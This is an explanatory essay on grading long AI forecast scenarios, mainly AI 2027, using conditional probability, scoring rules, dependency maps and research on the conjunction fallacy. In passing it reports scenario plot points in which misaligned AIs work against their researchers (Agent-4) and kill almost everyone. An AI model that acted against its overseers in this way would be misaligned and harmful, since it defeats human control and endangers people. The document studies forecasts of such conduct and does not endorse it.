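# Grading long AI scenarios after an early step fails

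## What a multi-step scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast is a prediction written as a story, in which each dated step leads to the next. An ordinary forecasting question asks how likely one event is by one deadline, and anyone can check the outcome when the deadline comes. A scenario contains dozens of events, and most of the later ones depend on earlier ones. If an early step turns out differently, much of the remaining story is about circumstances that never arose. It is then unclear whether a grader should mark the rest wrong, leave it unmarked or give it partial credit.

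*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed scenario of this kind. It begins in mid-2025, goes month by month through 2027, and has endings that run to 2030. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research until, late in 2027, those systems surpass humans at every task.

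The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* includes a plot strand that shows the grading problem well. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", China's leader commits to a national AI push and begins merging the country's AI research. Chinese intelligence agencies redouble their plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and they succeed in February 2027. The theft keeps China within a few months of the lead. That narrow gap makes the decision hard at the story's climax, when a committee of officials and company leaders must vote on whether to keep racing or slow down.

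Events have not followed this timetable. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story, and wrote that the Chinese awakening did not seem to have happened. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an estimate by the evaluation group METR to place AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead of the story.

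Suppose February 2027 passes without a theft. One grader could mark the theft prediction wrong because the text named that month. Another could object that the theft was a guess about what China would do if it mobilized, and China had not mobilized. The vote is even harder to grade, because it depends on the theft, which depends on the mobilization. Which grader is right depends on whether the text predicted the theft outright or only on the condition that China mobilized.

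### The stated aim of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which simulate how advanced AI might develop, and on comments from more than 100 people. Their first ending was the "race" ending, in which AI systems with goals opposed to those of humans kill almost everyone in 2030. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team also worried that with only one ending, readers would think them more confident than they were.

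At most one of the two endings can happen, so Kokotajlo and colleagues cannot have expected every event in the text. They still wanted readers to treat it as a forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote, and in a footnote they denied mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also invited grading, and in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) they recalled putting a lot of effort into filling the story with "concrete, falsifiable predictions".

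The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' modal year for human-level AI, meaning the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50 percent, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to arrival before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 14 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029 because the running total first passes 50 percent in that year.

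At launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI would progress more slowly in about four futures out of five. Arrival in mid-2027 fits that description in the same invented distribution, where 2027 is also the most likely year. The date also had a more mundane explanation, which is that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the work began. His median moved later during the writing, and Alexander admitted that changing the story to match would have been annoying. If 2028 begins without human-level AI, that will be an outcome that both Kokotajlo and Lifland had considered more likely than not.

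Their confidence also varied over the scenario. Through 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they thought progress from capable research engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. AI Futures Project's *About Us* names April 2027 as the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". A grader who gives chapters on early 2026 and late 2027 the same weight ignores the authors' own distinction between them.

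### Three claims a scenario can make

The boldest claim is that *this exact path will happen*, where a path is one complete run of outcomes through all the steps. Comparing the scenario with the record is enough to test this claim, and one clear miss anywhere refutes it. A detailed scenario is almost certain to contain such a miss. Lifland told AXRP that the team had to name specific goals for its fictional AIs, and he gave that particular guess perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. Five independent guesses at 20 percent each would all come true about once in three thousand tries. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true but detailed ones give people something to argue with, and that the team deliberately accepted a lower chance of being right in order to be detailed.

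A scenario can be less likely than not even if its author chooses the most likely event at every point. Lifland's example was a wild event with a 3 percent chance each month. An author who picks the more likely outcome every month would never include a wild event. But if the months are independent, the chance of going 24 months without one is 0.97^24, or about 48 percent. Lifland thought in hindsight that *AI 2027* probably contained too few such events.

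A more modest claim is that *each step follows if the one before it happens*. Each later step is then a conditional claim, and if its condition, the earlier step, doesn't happen, the claim is void, neither right nor wrong. If China doesn't mobilize, for example, the grader doesn't count the claim about the February theft. The grader sets aside the void claims and checks whether, where a condition was met, the next step followed as often as the author said it would.

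Under this reading, a critic can accept a step and reject the link after it. Tadepalli (2026) did this with METR's findings on faster AI research in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Among other objections, he argued that the findings bear on whether AI will automate AI research, but not on whether such automation leads to AI that matches top experts in every field. He noted that people who expect slow progress usually dispute that second transition, arguing that data from outside AI research is hard to collect. A grader who checked only whether the automation arrived would not address this disagreement.

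The *AI 2027* team has moved toward conditional claims. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, until August 2026 they had not been clear whether their dates for AI milestones allowed for governments slowing things down. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the authors assumed they did not. The team has since stated that its forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government imposes a long pause and superhuman AI arrives late, a forecast of what will actually happen is graded as a miss, whereas a forecast conditional on full speed is void. However, this means an author whose first step fails can void most of a scenario and receive hardly any grade.

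A scenario may also claim only that *the story is a useful rehearsal*. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their effort to the American military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan, and argued that describing the whole picture raises questions nobody had considered. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a happy ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. They learned something from that failure whether or not any chapter comes true. The test of a rehearsal is therefore how it helped the people who used it, and a match with events is at best indirect evidence of that.

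In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Lena Börjeson and colleagues sorted scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. As *scenario methods* describes it, their scheme classes both "what if" scenarios and plain forecasts as predictive. By that standard, a story made of conditional claims is still a prediction, and its author should still tell readers how it did. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI forecasts, described *AI 2027* differently in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calling it a "scary and vivid manifesto" with flourishes out of a thriller. Lifland would partly agree, since he said the team chose the form partly because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. But a text meant to move its readers can still contain checkable predictions.

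*AI 2027* makes more than one of these claims. Lifland said the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest matters, such as the timeline, the AIs' misalignment and the government's involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. The team wrote each period as a continuation of the one before, so the main steps are best read as conditional claims. But the first steps have no earlier step to depend on, so the team is accountable for those unconditionally.

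### Probabilities along a chain

Grading conditional claims takes a little probability theory, and a small invented scenario is enough to show it. It has three steps:

- **A**: a company automates most of its coding.
- **B**: the government takes security control of the company.
- **C**: governments sign a treaty on AI.

The author gives A a probability of 0.6. B has a probability of 0.5 if A happens and 0.2 if it does not. The treaty has a probability of 0.4 if both A and B happen, 0.3 if only B happens, and 0.1 if B does not happen, regardless of A.

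The 0.5 is a *conditional probability*, the chance of B among the futures in which A happens. It is defined as P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If A happens in 600 of 1,000 imagined futures, and both A and B happen in 300, then P(B given A) is 300 / 600 = 0.5.

The definition of conditional probability implies the *chain rule*, by which the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on all the steps before it. Three yes-or-no steps make eight possible paths. The author narrates one of them, A then B then C, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

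| A | B | C | Product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.120 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.180 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.030 |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.270 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.024 |
| no | yes | no | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.056 |
| no | no | yes | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.032 |
| no | no | no | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.288 |

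The narrated path, in which A, B and C all happen, is only the fourth most likely. The most likely path is one in which none of them happens, which nobody would write a scenario about. An author who narrates A, B and C may therefore be well calibrated and still expect the scenario to fail about seven times in eight.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 0.6 allows for both outcomes, so forecasters grade it with a scoring rule rather than marking it right or wrong. One such rule, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

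The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not.

The Brier score and the log score are both *proper* scoring rules, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 1, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, for an expected score of 0.20, which is worse. Under the log score, the penalty for saying 1 is infinite if the event does not happen, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score for a single event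 is 1.

The log score also suits chains of steps, because a grader gets the same total by scoring the whole path at once or by adding up the scores for each step. For example, if the first step has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the path has probability 0.25. Each step scores −0.693, and the sum, −1.386, is the log of 0.25. Brier scores for the steps do not generally add up to the Brier score for the path.

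Either rule needs a number, and a narrative often gives none. In the invented scenario, the company ends up not automating most of its coding, the government takes security control of it anyway, and no one signs a treaty. The author's own figures gave that path a probability of 0.056. As a claim that A, B and C would all happen, the story failed at its first step. As a set of conditional claims, it is almost entirely void, because both "B follows A" and "C follows A and B" needed A, but the government takeover it described did happen. As a rehearsal, it may have served officials well if the plans they drew from it did not depend on the company automating its coding first. The author did have a probability for a takeover without automation, the 0.2, but the story did not include it.

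## Breaking a scenario into claims that can be graded

The invented scenario had three labelled steps with a probability for each. A published scenario is prose, so a grader has to decide which sentences are predictions before scoring them. Graders choose differently, which can shift the final percentage by tens of points.

### Turning prose into claims

Some sentences in a scenario claim that an event will happen or that a quantity will reach some level. In its late-2026 chapter, for example, *AI 2027* has the stock market rise 30 percent over the year and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Other sentences claim that one event leads to another, sometimes with only the word "so" to mark the link. In the same scenario, hawks in the Chinese Communist Party warn that the country can no longer ignore the AI race, so the leader commits to a national push. The rest is background, such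 as the leader's old dream of an economy built on manufacturing. A grader should score events and links separately and leave out the background.

A predicted event can happen even though the scenario's causal link to it fails. The person who runs an independent tracker of *AI 2027* found that most capability predictions were late but several security predictions were early. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the story's Agent-2 was supposed to have that skill. The hacking claim was correct, but the link is doubtful because in the story the skill results from general progress that had not yet happened.

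Authors sometimes say which details of a scenario are incidental. In AI 2027, the Department of Defense contracts with OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI company, using a particular type of contract with a particular priority rating. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness". A fair grader checks whether the department started buying from the leading AI company and ignores the contract type and priority rating.

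Sentences that join two claims need splitting. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. It had forecast that an American backlash against data centers would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. The backlash did become a campaign issue, and the report marked the whole forecast partial. If it had listed the two claims separately and marked the election effect a miss, its strict count would have gained one hit in two tries instead of none in one.

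Each claim needs a date, and a scenario may offer several. The chapter "China Wakes Up" is headed "Mid 2026", but in it the merger of Chinese AI research takes another year. Alexander's summary for Astral Codex Ten has China waking up in early 2027, around the same time as the US government. The grader should use the date in the scenario itself and note the one in the summary.

How a claim is tested matters as much as its date. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have bet on two versions of "China wakes up." In March 2026, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had "CCP nationalizes AI Research" at 9 percent. Three months earlier, *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* stood at 40 percent. That market was about whether the Party's leaders would come to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously before 2027, and a yes required three of five listed signs, such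 as an official AGI goal with a rough timeline. Both markets were small and the prices are from different months, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a grader could use either version to test "China wakes up," and the two are very different claims.

Even a numerical claim can be hard to grade. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from 2025, put reality about a month behind the scenario, and needed a correction because it had used results from a successor to the benchmark in the prediction. The *AI 2027* team also predicted how much the public would care about AI. Judged by the survey it had chosen, this was the team's biggest error as of August 2026. Yet AI seemed to the team far more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. A grader with this kind of doubt should report it but keep the original test, because changing the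 test after seeing the result would let almost any claim pass.

Next, the grader marks whatever was already true at publication. For mid-2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the best AI agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. This proved correct but took no foresight, because their own footnote says that OpenAI's top plan already cost $200 a month and the coding agent Devin $500 at the time of writing.

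At least two people should grade the list separately and publish how often their grades matched before they discussed them, since people can judge the same prediction differently. Kokotajlo wrote in his August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that the hype around AI would begin to fade in 2024 and that growth in chatbot users would slow. One grader listed this among the predictions that seemed most wrong, but a reader replied that it had seemed "completely on the money".

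Finally, the grader maps which claims depend on which earlier steps. For each claim, the grader asks whether the author would still have expected it if a given earlier step had not happened. The answer can be yes, no, or "yes, but with less confidence", and the map should distinguish all three.

### What depends on "China Wakes Up"

In August 2026 the authors wrote that the previous chapter, on coding automation, was very accurate, but that this one was more of a miss. They said they are not China experts but would probably have heard if the Party had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a top priority.

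Some smaller claims in the chapter did better. The leading Chinese company was predicted to be about six months behind the best American models, and the authors judged that basically right, since one index of benchmark results put the gap at about four months. They also thought the prediction that China would have 12 percent of the world's AI computing power was still reasonable, though they had little data. But they doubted that the leading American companies had reached the predicted level of security, which meant protection against criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders.

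Two of these four claims held up, so a grader who weighted them equally would give the chapter half marks. But those two mostly describe things staying as they were. In the text, for example, China has "managed to maintain" its 12 percent. The government push was the one big change the chapter predicted, and later chapters build on it.

| Later claim in *AI 2027* | Date | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
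| China steals Agent-2's weights | Feb 2027 | More likely with the push, possible without it |
| 40% of China's AI computing power sits in one secure zone | Feb 2027 | The push |
| The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team | Feb 2027 | The theft |
| The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company | Feb 2027 | The theft |
| Those attacks do little damage | Feb 2027 | The theft and the secure zone |
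| DeepCent is only two months behind | Aug–Oct 2027 | The theft and the pooled chips |
| Opponents of a pause argue that it could hand China the lead | Sep–Oct 2027 | The two-month gap |
| AI upsets the job market for junior programmers | Late 2026 | Nothing from China |
| The Department of Defense contracts OpenBrain | Late 2026 | Nothing from China |
| AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list | Feb 2027 | Nothing from China |
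| Agent-3 codes better than any human | Mar 2027 | Nothing from China |
| Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them | Sep 2027 | Nothing from China |
| A leaked memo leads to a government oversight committee | Oct 2027 | Nothing from China |

The theft is the hardest row to place. In the story, Chinese agencies steal algorithmic secrets all the time and have had spies inside OpenBrain for years, so they could try to steal the weights without a national push, though the push is why they redouble their plans. If China did steal a leading model's weights in February 2027 without having mobilized, the theft would count as a correct prediction and as evidence against the link between mobilization and theft.

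State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a simpler version of the claim, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. This version has no condition and doesn't specify who the thief is, so such a theft by a criminal gang would make it correct even if the theft predicted in *AI 2027* were still graded a miss.

The American government's response needs more than one row. In the story, OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to officials before the theft, and they are impressed by its hacking ability. The President declines to nationalize the company but adds security requirements to its contract. None of this depends on China having acted. The extra security staff and the sabotage are responses to the theft. A grader who wrote "the US government responds" as a single claim could justify marking it either right or wrong.

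A claim can also depend on two earlier claims. DeepCent stays close in August because it has the stolen model and the use of nearly all of China's AI computing power. With the model but not the pooled chips, it would presumably fall further behind. The October vote also has two dependencies, since the committee exists because of a whistleblower but argues about a Chinese rival two months behind. A grader can't tell from the map how the vote would have gone without that rival.

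If this step fails and China does not mobilize, most of the technical story still holds. OpenBrain's successive models improve for other reasons, although the race affects what people are willing to do with them.

### What the existing scorecards count

Verdicts on a single scenario can differ widely, as they do for *What 2026 Looks Like*. When Alexander introduced *AI 2027*, he wrote of the earlier scenario's author, "He got it all right," then listed some wrong dates. In early 2025 another reader listed everything in its chapters for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably pass as a meaningful prediction, including "The hype is building", and gave each claim 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches.

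The yearly rows of that grading add up to 19 correct claims, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong, or 35 in all. The printed totals are 19, 8 and 6, which make 33. The stated average of 1.43 points fits neither set, though it would fit 21, 8 and 6. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, and perhaps did not update every figure. On the yearly rows, 54 percent of the claims were fully correct. The rate fell in the chapters on later years, from 7 of 9 in 2022 to 5 of 10 in 2023 and 7 of 16 in 2024.

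Kokotajlo and colleagues link to this grading on the front page of *AI 2027* as evidence that his predictions "have held up well". That is a fair summary, but one person did the grading in an hour.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, later reviewed the chapters on 2025 and 2026 with Kokotajlo himself, but gave no tally. She called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". He had foreseen AI agents in 2025 that browse the web and work for long stretches, and AI assistants maturing in 2026. He had also expected developers to train agents on the board game Diplomacy, assistants to play video games with their users, and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps. He conceded that these predictions were wrong, with some doubt about the one on propaganda. He thought he had been too optimistic about new chip factories, but said he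 had put too few numbers in the text for anyone to judge by how much.

The reader who graded the essay in 2025 also tried using OpenAI's o3-mini, an AI model, for the same work. The model extracted 29 predictions to the reader's 33, and the reader accepted 23 of them. Two were predictions the reader had missed. The model also merged separate claims, invented deadlines, skipped whole passages and graded a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future. Its correctness scores differed from the reader's by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale. It had no web search and is far weaker than current models, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI graders can do now. The person behind the *AI 2027* tracker has AI agents gather evidence every week and approves each change of status by hand.

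That tracker covers 53 predictions. About a year after the scenario came out, 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The headline figure of 51 percent was the share that were confirmed, ahead or on track (27 of 53). Counting only confirmed predictions lowers it to 26 percent. Excluding the untestable ones raises it to 61 percent, and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87 percent. *AI 2027* had coding agents scoring 85 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Although that deadline has passed, the lowest status the prediction can get is "behind", because none of the six levels means "wrong".

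A scenario's score also depends on whether partly correct claims get half credit. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It publishes two success rates, 48 percent counting only hits and 57 percent counting each partial as half a hit. In the latest round of ten forecasts, 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses gave rates of 20 percent and 45 percent. The report also warns readers to be suspicious of the partials because it is grading its own forecasts.

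| Scorecard | Claims | Full hits only | With half credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, chapters for 2022–2024 | 35 | 54% | 67% |
| *AI 2027* tracker | 53 | 26% (confirmed) | No partial grade |
| State of AI Report, all years | 69 | 48% | 57% |
| State of AI Report, forecasts from 2025 | 10 | 20% | 45% |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027 and an American government project to build it. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, reduced the essay to eight claims and judged three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The claim judged wrong was that openly available models would fade. Edison read it broadly, as a forecast that American companies would keep a lasting technical advantage, because the essay's policy advice depends on that reading. On a narrow reading,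 that the very best models would stay private, the claim was still true. One commenter agreed that the claim was wrong but didn't think it was clearly wrong.

Edison also left two claims out of the table. One was a forecast of AI companies' revenue, and actual revenue was running well behind it. Including it as a miss would have doubled the number of wrong claims. Edison did write down in advance what would reverse several verdicts. The open-model verdict goes back to "open" if open models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations running. The AGI condition is weaker because it depends on AI automating a "meaningful" share of research engineering, and Edison had not yet defined "meaningful".

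Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, sorted the same essay's forecasts by subject and gave no overall rate. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, while most of the political ones had failed or gone into reverse, though some still had time left. Dubach attributes the difference to computing and energy following steady trends, which coalitions and elections don't. The State of AI Report's record fits this only in part. In an analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, the report scored 75 percent on industry and 38 percent on geopolitics with half credit, but 67 percent on policy. The geopolitics figure rests on four forecasts and the policy figure on six, so both are weak evidence.

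### Easy claims and missing baselines

A list of mostly easy claims gets a high score. To try to correct for this, the person who graded *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2025 rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it), then multiplied difficulty by correctness. Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, which suggests that the easier claims raised the hit rate.

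However, multiplying by difficulty has the odd effect that a near miss of difficulty 5 earns 5 points, while a correct claim of difficulty 1 earns only 2. A wrong claim earns zero whether it was a modest extrapolation or a wild guess, so the method rewards bold claims without penalizing them when they are wrong.

A hit rate mostly lacks a baseline, meaning the score someone else would have got on the same claims. The State of AI Report argues that 50 percent is the wrong benchmark for its forecasts because most of them are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is a good argument, but it needs figures for how often such events happen. A 48 percent hit rate is impressive if they happen 20 percent of the time, but worse than picking at random if they happen 60 percent of the time.

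A few claims in *AI 2027* have a real baseline, because AI Futures Project compared them with a survey in which forecasters predicted AI progress during 2025. The forecasters expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The actual score was 81 percent, so they were too optimistic, as the scenario was. The scenario's revenue forecast was more accurate than theirs. It put the leading company at $18 billion a year, OpenAI reached about $20 billion, and the forecasters had guessed too low. A hit rate would record one miss and one near-exact hit for the scenario, but it wouldn't show that the forecasters had made the same mistake on SWE-bench.

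Even other forecasters are a biased comparison group. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades predictions, found that most of those it checked had overestimated progress. It pointed to a selection effect, in which people who make notable short-term predictions about AI tend to expect a lot from it. Edison raised the related problem that concrete claims are the easiest to grade and so crowd out strategic claims that may matter more.

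### Why linked claims distort a hit rate

A hit rate treats every claim as a separate test of the author, but claims that share a cause aren't separate tests. Suppose an author gives the Chinese push a probability of 0.6 and lists five consequences that will happen if and only if the push does. Each of the six claims then has a probability of 0.6, so the author should expect 3.6 hits on average. But the only possible results are six hits, with probability 0.6, and none, with probability 0.4.

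If the six claims were independent, a score of zero would have a probability of 0.4^6, or about 1 in 244, and would be strong evidence against the author. Here the probability is 0.4, and a zero means the author made one mistake, which the hit rate counts six times.

Real links are looser than that, and a standard formula shows how much they matter. If *n* claims are equally likely and every pair has correlation *r*, their average varies as much as the average of this many independent claims:

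n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten claims with a correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The 53 claims that the *AI 2027* tracker follows would be equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, even at a correlation of only 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation among those predictions, but it can hardly be zero when so many depend on the same AI boom. Correlation can also inflate authors' scores, since a single correct guess that investment would surge can count as separate hits for revenue, company valuations and data centers.

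Edison's table has the same weakness. Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's argument to a series circuit, in which one failed component breaks the whole. Three of the table's eight verdicts depend largely on whether AGI arrives by the end of 2027. If it does not, that prediction will be marked wrong, and the case for a government AGI project by 2028 and an intelligence explosion by 2029 will weaken too.

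A grader can avoid counting one failure several times by marking the failed step as a miss and listing the claims that depended on it underneath, ungraded. In *AI 2027*, if China's national AI push didn't happen, the grader would record one miss for the push and list the secure development zone under it. China's theft of US model weights would still be graded separately, because China could attempt it without the push.

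## Working out how much of the scenario should have come true

After listing the claims and mapping their links, a grader needs a baseline for the final score. A good baseline is the score to expect if all the scenario's stated probabilities were correct, and that score is lower than most readers would guess.

### How many hits to expect

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the one before it happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. For the whole scenario to have a 50 percent chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 percent.

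The first failure usually comes early. The chance that the first step happens is 0.8, the chance that the first two both happen is 0.8², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of steps that come true before the first failure:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … + 0.8^10 = 3.6

The first step fails one time in five, and the chance of at least one failure in the first four steps is 59 percent. An early failure is therefore normal even if the author got every probability right.

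The total number of hits can be higher than 3.6, because later steps may happen even after an earlier one has failed. How much higher depends on how likely each step is when the one before it did not happen.

| Chance of a step if the previous step failed | Average hits out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 6.4 |
| 80% | 8.0 |

Suppose the scenario scores three out of ten. A calibrated author has a 59 percent chance of scoring three or less if every failure rules out all the later steps, but less than a one in a thousand chance if failures make no difference to later steps. The story and the 80 percent probability at every step are the same in both cases, so a grader can't work out the expected score without knowing how likely the author thought the later steps would be if an earlier one failed.

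The A-B-C scenario is about automated coding, a government takeover and a treaty. Under those beliefs, the probabilities of the three events across all paths add up to 0.6 + 0.38 + 0.206, so the author should have expected about 1.2 hits. Adding the probabilities along the narrated path gives 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5, which is too high because it assumes that the earlier steps happened. The takeover, for example, is less likely without automation. In the invented outcome, only the takeover happened, so the scenario scored close to the expected number of hits even though it failed at its first step.

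### The likeliest step and the likeliest path

Many authors build a scenario by asking, at each point, what is most likely to happen next. This doesn't always produce the most likely path. In the A-B-C scenario, automation is more likely than not, so the author includes it. The takeover then has a probability of 0.5. If the author leaves it out, the treaty has a probability of only 0.1, so the author leaves that out too. The resulting path, in which only automation happens, has a probability of 0.27. Including the takeover instead leads to a path with a probability of 0.18. But the most likely path, at 0.288, is the one where none of the three events happens.

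This is because events are more predictable without automation. In those futures, "no takeover, no treaty" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After automation, the most likely continuation has a probability of only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Automation is more likely than no automation at the first step, 0.6 to 0.4, but not by enough to offset this difference.

Even the most likely path can be a poor guide to what to expect. If ten steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the most likely path is the one where all ten happen, but its probability is only 11 percent. The chance that exactly eight steps happen is 30 percent, because there are 45 pairs of steps that could be the two that fail.

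The same habit makes a scenario's dates too early. Suppose a project has five consecutive stages, and each independently takes 3 months with probability 0.5, 6 months with probability 0.3 and 12 months with probability 0.2. An author who gives every stage its most likely length will have the project finish in 15 months, which has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. The most likely total is 27 months, which is also the median. A stage can overrun by much more than it can finish early, so surprises mostly add delay.

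Critics of *AI 2027* have made this objection, arguing that Kokotajlo and colleagues strung together their best guess for each step and that the story therefore runs faster than their overall forecast. The team replied that the story was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes. Those modes were for a single milestone, the arrival of a superhuman coder. Like the 27 months, they are forecasts of the total time and already allow for some stages overrunning.

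The reply is a good one for the headline date. According to Alexander's account for Astral Codex Ten, the 2027 date started out as Kokotajlo's median, and nobody got it by adding up short stages. But the distinction is less clear for the rest of the story. Lifland told AXRP that even for timelines, one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode. Events with no natural scale, such as which technical breakthrough comes next, have no median, and their mode depends on how the author divides up the possibilities.

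The way an author divides up the possible outcomes affects which one looks most likely. Suppose an author thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an advanced AI ends up with the goals its developers intended, and a 10 percent chance of each of six different kinds of bad goals. The good outcome is the most likely of the seven, even though the AI has bad goals in 60 percent of futures. *AI 2027* dealt with this by first deciding that its AI would be misaligned, and only then picking a specific set of goals. That is a sensible way to write a story, but it means that a grader should count the broad and specific claims separately, and expect far fewer of the specific ones to come true.

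### How detail inflates belief

So far the author's probabilities have been correct. In practice, writing or reading a detailed story tends to push them up.

The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which studied the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that this suspension would happen.

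The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters therefore rated the two events together as more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though the combination includes the suspension. The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten or more.

| Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
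| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000: 2.2% | Earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The added cause seems to account for much of the error. In another of their experiments, 115 students read about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, and judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58 percent chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the causal link by making the man over 55 a different person, Mr. G., and the error rate fell to 29 percent in a new group of 90. Their explanation is that people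 find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are together. The conditional probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the pair.

This is a particular problem for scenario forecasts because they consist of causes and effects. A reader of *AI 2027* who finds it plausible that a mobilized China would steal an American model may then believe that China will probably mobilize and steal one.

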